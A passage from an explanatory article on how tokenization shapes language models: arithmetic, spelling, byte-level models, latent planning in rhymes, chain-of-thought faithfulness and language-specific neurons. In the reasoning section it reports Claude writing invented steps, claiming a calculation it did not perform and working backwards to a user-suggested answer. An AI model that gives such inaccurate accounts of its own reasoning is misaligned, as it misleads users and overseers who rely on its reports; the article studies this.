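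The largest gain was in arithmetic. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a million becomes 100·000·0, and the value of the first group depends on how many digits come after it. Grouping from the right, as people do with commas, gives 1·000·000, in which each group stands for millions, thousands or units. This change alone raised the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%, so the model was evidently already capable of better arithmetic than it showed with the canonical tokens.

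### Why the altered text looks misspelled

Base models, which have not yet had chatbot training, did much worse. When the researchers gave a base model a request for a recipe to make for guests, split into single characters, it began, "I aam glade tio hear". At best, about 32% of the words base models wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words. The writing improved sharply after the first stage of chatbot training, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses.

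To find out which part of this training mattered, the researchers repeated it on a small Llama model and changed one element at a time. The important element was a clear boundary between the instruction and the response. With the usual markers between them, 79% of the words in the model's answers were on the list, compared with only 7% without markers. But markers alone were not enough. When the researchers cut ordinary responses in two and treated the first half as the instruction, only 18% of the words in the model's answers were on the list.

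Their explanation is that both kinds of model understand the altered words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues text in the style it finds, so it adds more misspellings. A chatbot model has learned to answer fluently however badly the user writes. Two tests with Llama-3.1-8B support this. In the first, the models had to repeat a word given in unusual tokens. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the chatbot model 92.0%. In the second, they had to pick the misspelled word from a pair. One word was a real misspelling in canonical tokens, and the other was spelled correctly but given in unusual tokens. The base model scored 48.2% and the chatbot model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

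The second test is ambiguous on its own, because a model that couldn't recognise any kind of misspelling would also score about 50%. The base model's garbled writing makes the researchers' explanation more plausible. Either way, the model can often identify a word from its pieces without being able to tell whether they spell it correctly, whereas a person who could see the letters could do both.

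### The effect in other languages

English may be an easy case, since tokenizers and training data both favour it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* extends the experiment to 27 languages and six benchmarks. Averaged over the languages, random tokenization lowered the performance of Llama-3.1-8B by 24%, Qwen3-8B by 11% and Gemma-3-12B by 10%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered it by 41%, 16% and 21%, respectively.

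Performance fell most in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. Qwen lost little performance in English, French and Russian, for example, but more in Basque and Hungarian. The study excluded Bengali, Tamil and several other languages because Qwen's canonical tokenization already splits them into nearly single characters, which left little to alter.

Most of the loss remained when the researchers used only alternative tokenizations of almost the same length as the canonical one, so the position of the boundaries matters as well as the length of the input. They couldn't separate this effect from differences in how much training text each language had, so heavy splitting may partly reflect scarce data.

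The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B further on English science questions, each presented in up to 30 different tokenizations. Its accuracy on such questions, averaged over all the languages, rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical tokens and from 66.0% to 69.2% with single characters. The model had mainly become better at the questions, however they were tokenized. The relative loss from using single characters barely changed, from 16.0% to 15.5%, although the researchers describe the result as an improvement in robustness.

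### Counting characters to break a line

Models demonstrably use information about how many characters their tokens contain. Much of their training text, such as old emails, program code and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although it receives only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

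In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is *aluminum*. With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, so it doesn't fit, and the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku works this out in four stages:

1. Each token's embedding contains information about its length in characters.
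2. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a running count since the last line break. They start from a rough estimate of about four characters per token and correct it if the tokens are longer or shorter than average.
3. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines and so estimate how much room is left.
4. Near the end, the model compares this room with the length of the word it is about to write.

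As the count goes from 1 to 150, the average vector follows a twisting curve through about six dimensions rather than a straight line. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, and more distant counts are easy to tell apart. The curve also simplifies the comparison in the third stage. An attention head can rotate the curve for the current count so that, say, 45 lines up with a line width of 50. The head then responds strongly whenever the line is nearly full, whatever its width.

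To check that the model uses this count, Gurnee and colleagues changed it while leaving the text as it was:

new vector = original vector − average vector for 42 + average vector for another count

Changing the count in this way changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse at line breaks but hardly changed them elsewhere. Such a specific effect is good evidence that the vectors represent the length of the line and that the model uses them for that purpose.

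They also disrupted the count by inserting the string "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. Some of the counting heads react to this string, which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to program code. It drew their attention away from the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect. The string "@@" also caused errors when the model was explicitly prompted to choose the shorter of two texts. The model therefore seems to use the same information about length for more than one task, and errors in that information lead to matching errors in behaviour.

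This is stronger evidence for the content claim than the letter probes, because it includes interventions and predictable mistakes. But the evidence is about length, and a model could know that *berry* has five characters without knowing which ones. The count is also approximate. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to read the count from the vectors after the model's second layer, the typical error was about five characters.

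Training data may explain why models track line width so much better than they count the r's in *strawberry*. In every document with fixed-width lines, the model has to use the length of each line to predict where it breaks, and even a model with 70 million parameters learns to do this. Text in which the next token depends on the number of r's in a word is much rarer.

### Models that read bytes

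Some models have no learned vocabulary and read text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. The drawback is that a byte model has to process about four times as many positions for the same text.

*Byte Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained on bytes scored about 40% higher on CUTE, in relative terms, than transformers trained on ordinary tokens. The byte-trained models also learned to form larger local units internally, without a tokenizer to group the bytes. This suggests that units larger than a letter are useful to models whether or not their input comes in such units.

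Researchers can also convert a trained token-based model into a byte-based one. *Bolmo* (Smith, Ponti and colleagues, 2025) did this with relatively little additional training, and the resulting models were strong on spelling tasks and competitive on standard benchmarks. They still group bytes into larger patches before the main layers, so they replace the tokenizer with another way of dividing the text.

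Zhang and colleagues cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, without using patches. They kept the 256 single bytes, some control symbols and a few spare places. At first the model could barely predict text. They then trained it on encyclopedia articles and on dictionary entries, conversations and code that the original model had written or answered. Its predictions of English text returned to their original quality within the first 100 steps, but its predictions of Chinese took nearly the whole run.

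Partway through training, the byte model failed to give the Chinese equivalent of any of 12 English technical terms, such as "hash table". Yet it could answer questions about all 12 terms when they were asked in Chinese with the English term in brackets. It had kept the concepts but lost their connection to the written Chinese words. Further training restored that connection.

The finished model mostly scored about the same as the original on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but it lost four to five points on a Chinese exam. The table gives the results for spelling and knowledge of Chinese characters, all without written reasoning.

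| Task | Original model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| Spell an English word | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 83.8% | 94.0% |
| Replace a letter | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Insert a letter | 21.2% | 44.2% |
| Give a Chinese character's pronunciation | 98.0% | 91.5% |
| Count a Chinese character's strokes | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Pick the Chinese character that sounds the same | 96.5% | 57.5% |

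The gains confirm that hidden letters cause some of ordinary models' mistakes, but not all of them, because the byte model has every letter in its input and still fails at more than half of the insertions. When both models could reason in writing first, their averages on CUTE were almost equal, at 89.4% and 91.2%. An ordinary model can make up for most of its disadvantage by writing out the letters before working with them.

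The losses show which knowledge was most closely tied to the old vocabulary. In the original model, nearly every Chinese character was contained in a token, and the model could attach facts such as pronunciation to that token. The three bytes that replaced that token contain no information about sound or strokes. The model had to relearn which facts went with each character, and reasoning in writing did not recover the ones it had lost.

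All these results come from a single trained version of the byte model, which Zhang and colleagues have not released for others to check. The experiment shows that most of the model's abilities could move to a new vocabulary with modest retraining. But the retraining adjusted every weight in the model, so the original model may have relied on its tokens in ways that the retraining replaced.

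## Whether each output token is a step of thought

The stronger version of the step claim is that each forward pass, and so each token a model writes, completes one piece of thinking. A model adding two numbers would work out the first digit of the answer, write it down, and only then work out the second. This version would be wrong if a single pass could determine a word that the model writes much later, or if a model could write long stretches of reasoning whose content was unrelated to its answer.

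### One sum in one step or three

Regrouping the digits a model reads can nearly double its arithmetic accuracy, and the tokenizer also determines how many digits the model must write at once. Llama 3 writes 578 as one token, so it must choose all three digits in a single forward pass, while Gemma 2 writes one digit per token and uses three passes.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the effect of what a model reads from the effect of what it writes. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on only three-digit addition. The vocabulary contained every number from 0 to 999, so they could present each problem as whole numbers or as single digits and independently require the answer in either form, which gave four kinds of model.

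They also wrote every number backwards, which turned 347 + 231 = 578 into 743 + 132 = 875. People add from the right because carries move to the left. With the digits reversed, no digit of the answer depends on a later one, so a model can add in the order it writes: first 7 + 1 = 8, then 4 + 3 = 7, then 3 + 2 = 5.

Once the models were trained, Baeumel and colleagues tried to read the answer from the vector at the equals sign, the last position before the model starts to write. In the models that wrote one digit at a time, linear probes could read the 8, but they read the 7 and the 5 correctly little more often than the 10% expected from guessing. In the models that wrote whole numbers, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. The pattern was the same whether the input was split into digits or given as whole numbers.

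The result for whole numbers is unsurprising, since a model must settle all the digits of 875 before writing it as a single token. The result for single digits is more informative. Models that write one digit per token apparently work out a digit, write it, and go on to the next, as the step claim predicts. A failed probe shows only that the later digits were hard to read, but more powerful probes gave the same result. So the step claim can be true of a model, but the size of the step depends on the tokenizer, and the same sum is one step for one model and three for another.

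Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which at each position depends only on the next token, so a model is under no direct pressure to compute anything further ahead. They call this the minimal computation hypothesis. They also argue that whole-number output is harder to learn because a model gets no partial credit for the digits it has right. That isn't quite correct. If a model has learned two of the three digits and spreads its probability evenly over the third, the right number's probability rises from 1/1000 to 1/10, and the loss falls from 6.9 to 2.3. Three separate digit losses would add up to the same 2.3. But the whole-number model has to compute all three digits in one pass through four layers, which may be enough to make the task harder to learn.

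Their accuracy table fits less well with their main conclusion, which is that output tokenization drives performance and input tokenization hardly matters.

| The model reads | The model writes | Sums entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| digits | digits | 100.0% |
| digits | a whole number | 98.9% |
| whole numbers | digits | 98.6% |
| whole numbers | a whole number | 85.3% |

Among the models that write whole numbers, those that read digits score 13.6 points higher than those that read whole numbers, slightly more than the 13.3 points that models reading whole numbers gain from writing digits. On these figures, the input matters as much as the output, and only models that both read and write whole numbers do badly. The table covers just the five most accurate checkpoints of each kind, which the researchers had selected for probing, so it doesn't show how often training failed. The training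 curves over ten random starts better support their conclusion that the input format "hardly matters", because models with the same kind of output learned at similar speeds and with similar reliability. But the conclusion is too strong when applied to the accuracy of the best models.

Baeumel and colleagues then repeated the experiment with numbers in their normal order, where the first digit of the answer can depend on later digits. In 347 + 281 = 628, the answer starts with 6 instead of 5 only because 4 + 8 produces a carry. The loss still scores one digit at a time, but a model can't reliably get the first digit right without taking later ones into account. In models that read and wrote digits, probes at the equals sign identified the second digit of the answer 29% of the time, up from 11% with reversed numbers. In models that read whole numbers and wrote digits, the probes' accuracy rose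 from 12% to 69% for the second digit and from 18% to 56% for the third.

The models therefore compute part of a later token when the current token depends on it. The gap between 29% and 69% is another sign that input matters, since both kinds of model write their answers the same way.

These are tiny models with one task, and no one can vary the tokenization of input and output separately in a large commercial model, because it uses one tokenizer for both. Baeumel and colleagues cite indirect evidence from larger models. Those that treat a three-digit number as one token have developed a separate pathway for each digit position, while those that split numbers into digits have developed only one. If tokenization does change how much a model computes in each step, many published comparisons of arithmetic ability are between models with different step sizes. Of 120 recent papers on numerical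 reasoning that the researchers surveyed, 83 compared models across the two kinds of tokenization without mentioning the difference.

### Choosing a word before writing it

As with the carry in addition, a word in ordinary English can depend on one that comes later. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write *a* or *an*, and the right choice depends on a noun it hasn't written yet.

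Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used sentences like this one to test five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose *a*. Only the largest reliably chose *an* where it was needed, in more than 80% of cases. The researchers examined the models with transcoders. These are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they approximate a model's MLPs using a small number of active features at a time. Features for *accountant* were already active when the model was about to write *an*. Switching these features off made *an* less likely. Multiplying their activations by five often corrected models that had wrongly chosen *a*.

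One could object that a model treats *an accountant* as a single long word and so does no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found the same kind of mechanism where a model had to choose between *is* and *are* before a number, as in "there is 1", a phrase much less like a single word.

They set a fairly demanding standard for planning. An internal state must cause the model to write a particular later word, and must also shape the words in between so that they lead up to it. For example, suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents *Austin*. Removing that state might stop it from writing *Austin* two tokens later. But the model would write *is* next whatever the capital was, so the state doesn't meet the second condition. Being able to predict later tokens from a model's vectors is even weaker evidence of planning, since the later tokens of a model that only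 writes even numbers are very predictable even though it doesn't need to plan them.

In 2025, Anthropic reported a case that meets this standard over a longer distance. Claude 3.5 Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun writing the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then find a rhyme.

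When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break in the carrot poem, the model ended the next line with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word *like*, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In 25 other poems, inserting a new word at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had no effect at other positions.

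In this couplet, the pass at the line break did much of the computation for a word that came seven words later, so that pass completed more than its own piece of thinking. After the line break, the model still had to choose the words leading up to "rabbit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tools missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku sometimes improvises.

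The evidence from open models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and reports that altering the models' internal vectors could change the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes trained on 1,000 couplets predicted the rhyme much better from the last word of the first line and from the line break than from positions inside the second line. The effect was stronger in larger models. But the last word of the first line determines what will rhyme with it, so information about the rhyme would be available there even in a model that did not plan.

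Hanna and Ameisen found less planning when they applied their own standard. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half of 985 couplets and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom adapted the rest of the line to it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the most negative result, from tests of four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the two setups where inserting a rhyme feature substantially changed the model's choice of rhyme word, it did so only at the last position before the rhyme. Inserting the feature at the line break made the model output the corresponding word as the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but left the rhyme at the end unchanged.

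Jacopin had to find his features by a different method from Anthropic's, so he might have inserted the wrong ones. To avoid that problem, he also replaced the entire vector at the line break, in every layer, with one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. These models can still use attention to look back at the earlier rhyming word when they reach the end of the line, and they probably do. Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition, not a refutation, because he estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the models he tested.

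### What one step passes to the next

Many recent models write out a long stretch of reasoning, sometimes thousands of tokens, before they answer. Here the step claim seems most natural, because the text reads like someone working through a problem. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, propose a different way to look at it. They describe the tokens as the state of a computation, meaning whatever the next step needs in order to continue:

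S₀ = the user's input

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

M is one forward pass, including the choice of a token, and ⊕ appends that token to the text. The next pass receives only the longer text.

Levy and colleagues compare a language model generating text to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In that time, they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, but they might do several calculations in their head before writing anything. They might also use abbreviations that only they understand. Someone who later read the board as an ordinary explanation could easily misunderstand it.

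The Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, give a mathematical example. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and one can compute each number from those before it:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

A program that writes down each number as it goes needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42. That list doesn't explain how the program reached 42, because it leaves out the multiplications and additions. Another program might work out two numbers at a time and write only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. A third might add ten to each number when writing it and subtract ten when reading it back, so its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This would work just as well, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them.

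The example shows that a sequence can be essential to a computation even if it omits most of that computation or means something different to its reader. It doesn't show that language models use private codes. Levy and colleagues cite better evidence for omissions from several studies in which a model's written reasoning left out something that had influenced its answer.

Levy and colleagues also say that only the tokens carry information from one pass to the next. In practice, a transformer stores vectors from earlier positions in a key-value cache, and attention reads those vectors at every later step. Levy and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the cache only saves time, because the model could recompute the cached vectors from the tokens.

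That is true, but it makes the whiteboard a misleading comparison. The person in the room loses every calculation they didn't write down, whereas a transformer either keeps its earlier vectors or recomputes exactly the same ones. It is more like a person who relives every previous interval, with all the thoughts they had, before starting a new one.

In the carrot poem, the line break is the same token whether the next rhyme is *rabbit* or *green*, so a reader can't tell the plan from it. Haiku's vector at the line break contained the plan, and later passes used it. The tokens of the first line determined that vector, but no token expressed the plan. A model can therefore pass on intermediate results without writing them down, as long as they follow from text it has already read.

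Unlike the stored vectors, a written token can carry a result from the model's last layer back to its first. Each layer's attention reads only what earlier positions computed in the layers below it, so if a pass reaches a result only in its last layer, no later pass can get that result from the cache and start working on it in the first layer. This is one reason writing out intermediate steps helps with long problems, which may need more steps in sequence than the model has layers. When a program picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, the written token also records which one it picked, which the stored vectors don't determine.

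This route is narrow. If a vocabulary has 131,072 entries, one token can carry at most

log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits

and usually it carries much less, because some tokens are far more likely than others. In the textbook example where *all* had a probability of 0.44, writing *all* conveys only about 1.2 bits. By comparison, a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, though no model could use all of that capacity.

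A token can communicate at most seventeen bits, but that doesn't limit how much thinking went into it. A jury's verdict of *guilty* or *not guilty* takes only one bit to report, however long the jury deliberated. Seventeen bits is also enough for many purposes. Any whole number from 0 to 999 needs only ten bits, and a thousand tokens of reasoning can carry up to 17,000.

### Reasoning that describes the wrong problem

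Developers often call this written reasoning a "chain of thought" or a "thinking trace". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that these names are harmful. They accept that the tokens improve a model's answers, but deny that users can rely on the tokens to follow how the model reached an answer or to judge whether it is right.

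DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in its reasoning model R1, which wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem, as if it had realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person's "aha" signals a change in mental state, but a language model has no such state to change. Its next forward pass differs from the last only in that the text is one token longer.

This argument is hasty, because the pass that produced "aha" may itself have computed something new, such as a conflict between two earlier results, and later passes can read its vectors. Experiments on the model's internal states are needed to test whether that happened. The word "aha" doesn't establish that it did, since the model was trained on many texts in which people write "aha".

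Their experimental evidence is more persuasive. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Most of the models had to write out a search before giving the path. The researchers generated the training examples with A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly picks the most promising one. Every step of such a search is either legal or not, so a program could check the models' reasoning line by line, which is practically impossible with R1's rambling English.

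One group of models learned from mazes, correct searches of those mazes, and correct paths through them. A second group learned from the same mazes and paths, but with each maze paired with a search from an unrelated one. A third group learned from the paths without any searches. The table shows how often each group found a path, first in new mazes of the kind it had trained on and then in open, cave-like mazes.

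| Training | Familiar kind of maze | Cave-like maze | Correct paths that followed a valid search (familiar kind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% | |
| Correct searches | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Searches from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

The models trained on irrelevant searches never wrote a valid search before a correct path, yet they solved slightly more mazes than the models trained on correct searches. In a second set of models, trained on another kind of cave-like maze, those that learned from irrelevant searches solved 89.1% of familiar mazes, compared with 56.2% for those that learned from correct searches.

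Inconsistency hurt performance. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the searches in the training data, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the proportion of swapped searches grew. They suggest that a consistent pattern in the tokens matters more than whether the tokens are correct.

So writing the search raised accuracy from 10% to about 83%, although the search had nothing to do with the maze the model had to solve. This could happen in at least two ways. The model might use the extra forward passes to work on the real maze in its vectors while it writes irrelevant tokens. Or it might learn general facts from the searches during training, such as which squares are next to each other. We can't tell these explanations apart from the accuracy figures, but on either one, the model doesn't solve the maze by the steps it writes.

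Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced R1, rewarded the models for correct paths regardless of how they got there, and it didn't make those paths more likely to follow a valid search. In the models that had learned from correct searches of cave-like mazes, accuracy on that kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

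If every token were a step of thought, we would also expect a model to write more tokens for harder problems. For familiar mazes it did, and the lengths of its searches and of the A* searches ranked the mazes in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. For mazes of a different kind, the correlation was 0.02. Kambhampati and colleagues add that a model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long searches when given a grid with no walls, where the path is obvious. The amount a model writes is therefore a poor measure of how much work a problem takes.

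Readable reasoning may also mislead people. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants couldn't check the answers themselves. Showing them a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

### When the written steps are real

The best reply to Kambhampati and colleagues is that a model's ability to benefit from meaningless reasoning doesn't show that its reasoning is normally meaningless. A person who has learned to find their way around a dark house by touch still uses their eyes when the lights are on. The models trained on swapped searches had no chance to learn to use a search, because the content of the searches in their training data never helped with finding the path. The models trained on correct searches did have that chance, and on familiar mazes, 97.7% of their correct paths followed a valid search, which has too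 many legal steps to be written by accident.

This reply isn't conclusive, because a model could write out a perfect search and still find the path by some other means. To find out, researchers need to look inside the model or intervene. The evidence so far suggests that models sometimes do use the steps they write.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, trained GPT-2 on puzzles such as this: every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax, so is Rex a blicket or a gorple? They applied the model's output step to its vectors while it wrote out its reasoning. In the early steps, the vectors favoured the next link in the chain, such as *wug*, and they favoured the final answer only at the last step. The early preference for *wug* is unsurprising, since the model was about to write it. The fact that the vectors didn't yet favour *blicket*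 is more significant, because a model that had settled on its answer before writing out the reasoning would probably have shown signs of it.

Anthropic found that some of the steps Claude wrote out were real and others were invented, and that the text alone didn't show which were which. When Claude calculated a square root, it had features for the intermediate result it described. When it had to calculate the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When a user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

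Part of the disagreement is about words. Kambhampati and colleagues say they don't object to research on how the tokens help the model itself, and they allow that people may sometimes be able to interpret the tokens correctly. But they argue that correct interpretations may be accidental and that users shouldn't depend on them. That is good advice for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't settle whether a given token was a step in reaching that answer, which can vary between problems even within one model.

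### Reasoning in vectors instead of tokens

If tokens carry so little information, a model might reason better without them. Researchers have tried this by letting a model pass a vector directly from one step to the next. A vector might keep several possibilities open at once, which researchers call superposition, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

A method called Soft Thinking does this without any extra training. Instead of the embedding of one chosen token, the next pass receives a mixture of all the embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

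soft token = sum of P(token) × embedding(token), over the whole vocabulary

If a model gave *left* a probability of 0.6 and *right* 0.4, the next input would be a blend of the two words, and the model could in principle pursue both.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that using a soft token, which blends several possible tokens, usually makes almost no difference to a model's internal vectors compared with using the single most likely token. They replaced individual soft tokens in this way while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, solved mathematics problems. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the originals. For the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the average was 0.998.

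One reason is that the blends were close to single tokens. In QwQ-32B, their average uncertainty was about the same as that of two tokens with probabilities of 95.5% and 4.5%. When the probability was more spread out, it was usually over punctuation or prepositions. A mixture of "(" and "{" keeps open two ways of writing a formula, but not two ways of solving the problem.

Training models to predict one token at a time also seems to make them narrow their predictions toward a single token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, another open model, blends in which every token had equal weight. The model's predictions still narrowed sharply in the last layers. This didn't happen in a copy with random weights, and the effect was stronger in versions of Pythia saved later in training.

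Another method, Coconut, trains the model to reason without choosing tokens from the vocabulary, by feeding the vector from its last layer back in as the next input. On the puzzles about Rex, GPT-2 got 85.3% right with written reasoning and 99.0% with Coconut. Coconut's developers had reported that the vectors explored several chains of reasoning at once. But when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the vector steps from the trained model, it still got 99.0% right. Three other models lost at most one point. The final answer was already dominant at the first step, so the model had found a shortcut that produced the answer in a single pass, and the vector steps only copied it along.

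Small models trained from scratch to reason in vectors gave different results on a simplified version of the puzzles. A two-layer model got 94.5% right with its vector steps and 13.8% without them. In the intermediate steps, its vectors gave the most weight to the correct next link but also gave substantial weight to wrong links from the same point. These models do seem to reason in steps, but each step holds several candidates at once and doesn't correspond to any single token.

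## Whether a model knows which language a token belongs to

A token's language, unlike its spelling, can change from one text to the next. *Chat* is a friendly conversation in English and a cat in French. *Gift* is a present in English, poison in German and "married" in Swedish. Like *pain*, *chat* belongs to a language only when it is used in a particular text, and in "Le chat dort" ("The cat is sleeping") it is French.

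Some tokens have no language of their own, even in context. A comma or a 7 doesn't become French by appearing in a French newspaper. The fragment *issant* can be French only as part of a French word, and in "She ordered a croissant" it is part of a word that English has borrowed. So saying that a model knows a token is French has a clear meaning only when the token is used as a word or part of one, and the context determines that word's language.

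### Four properties that usually go with a token's language

In ordinary text, a model could track any of four other properties instead of a word's language and usually get the same answer. One is the token's identity, since *fromage* rarely occurs outside French. The others are the script, the language of the passage, and the language the model has to write next. The table shows texts in which these properties would lead to different answers, and its last column gives the language of the final word.

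| Text | Script | Passage | To write next | Final word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le chat | Latin | French | French | French |
| The French word for "cat" is *chat* | Latin | English | English | French |
| Traduis en anglais : chat | Latin | French | English | French |
| koshka spit | Latin | Russian | Russian | Russian |

The third text asks for a translation into English. The fourth is Russian for "the cat is sleeping", written in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, and its last word is spelled like the English word *spit*.

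A neuron that is active on French newspapers and inactive on English ones could be tracking any of these properties except script. Experiments on ordinary text can't distinguish between them. More useful experiments change one property and keep the others fixed, for example by writing Russian in Latin letters to change only the script.

### Finding language-associated units

Most of the research starts by looking for neurons, or features of a sparse autoencoder, that are active mainly in one language. The usual method, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the model text in several languages and records how often each neuron has a value above zero. For language k, call this share of tokens p(k). The researchers then rescale the shares so that they add up to one, and compute the entropy of the result:

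q(k) = p(k) / sum of p over all languages

entropy = −sum of q(k) × ln q(k)

Suppose there are only three languages and two neurons:

| Neuron | English | French | German | Rescaled shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 36% | 2% | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.39 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |

Neuron B has the highest entropy possible with three languages, so its activity doesn't indicate which language the text is in. Neuron A has low entropy and counts as a French neuron. In practice, researchers discard neurons that are rarely active in any language and keep the roughly 1% of all neurons with the lowest entropy.

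In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B with 21 languages. They found 269 neurons for French, 681 for Chinese, 1,492 for Tibetan and only 61 for English. Related languages shared many neurons. Swedish and Danish, for example, had 290 in common. Most of the neurons were in the second half of the model, with a peak around layers 27 and 28 of 32.

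Neuron A is active on only 36% of French tokens, so it can't be a label that the model attaches to every French token. It may respond to something that is merely common in French, such as accented letters or the word *de*. The same doubt applies to sparse features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports 540 features specific to one language among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. To qualify, a feature had to be active in at least 98% of a language's texts, but it needed to be active on only a little over 10% of the language's tokens.

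Andrylie and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activated it. It described one English feature as responding to conversation and storytelling, including idioms and filler words, and another as responding to items such as numbers, dates and conjunctions in formal writing. Neither description mentions English. Yet counting which features were active identified a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification program. Features can evidently be a reliable sign of a language even if none of them represents that language.

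The entropy method also misses some neurons, because it considers only whether a value is above zero. Suppose a neuron is active on every token, with values near 3 in French and near 1 in English and German. Its values separate French perfectly, yet its entropy is the maximum. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the full range of a neuron's values in each pair of languages:

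overlap = ∫ min(density in language 1, density in language 2) dv

Here v is the neuron's value. The overlap is 1 if the neuron's values have the same distribution in both languages and 0 if the distributions are completely separate. The new method selects a neuron if its values for one language, or a small group of languages, barely overlap with those for the rest. Of the English neurons it found, 63 to 72% had a negative average on English text, so the entropy method would have treated them as inactive there. The earlier count may have found so few English neurons partly because of its method.

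### Switching the units off

To find out whether a model uses these neurons, the researchers who developed the overlap method took the neurons for one of seven languages and replaced their values with the average for the other six. They then tested Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension and school mathematics. Accuracy in the language whose neurons they had changed fell by an average of 4.9 points on reading and 9.4 on mathematics, while accuracy in the other languages changed by 0.2 points or less on average. Replacing the values probably impairs the model's reading as well as its writing, because the reading test is multiple choice and doesn't require the model to write in the language.

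To test whether the damage came simply from pushing the model into an unusual state, the researchers moved other, randomly chosen neurons equally far from their normal values. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the language neurons, and the increase was equal in every language.

Chinese was an exception, because the method found almost no neurons for Chinese alone. Of the neurons associated with it, 93% were also associated with another language, most often Japanese. When the researchers changed the 232 neurons shared by just these two languages, the loss rose by 1.24 on Chinese text and 0.92 on Japanese. The two languages have very different grammars, but Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so these neurons may well respond to the characters. Script doesn't explain the 78 neurons shared by Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, because Vietnamese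 uses the Latin alphabet.

These results show that the model depends on certain neurons for certain languages, but not that those neurons represent which language a text is in. A neuron that helps the model find the verb in a German sentence would also be specific to German, and changing it would make the model worse only at German.

### Changing the language of the reply

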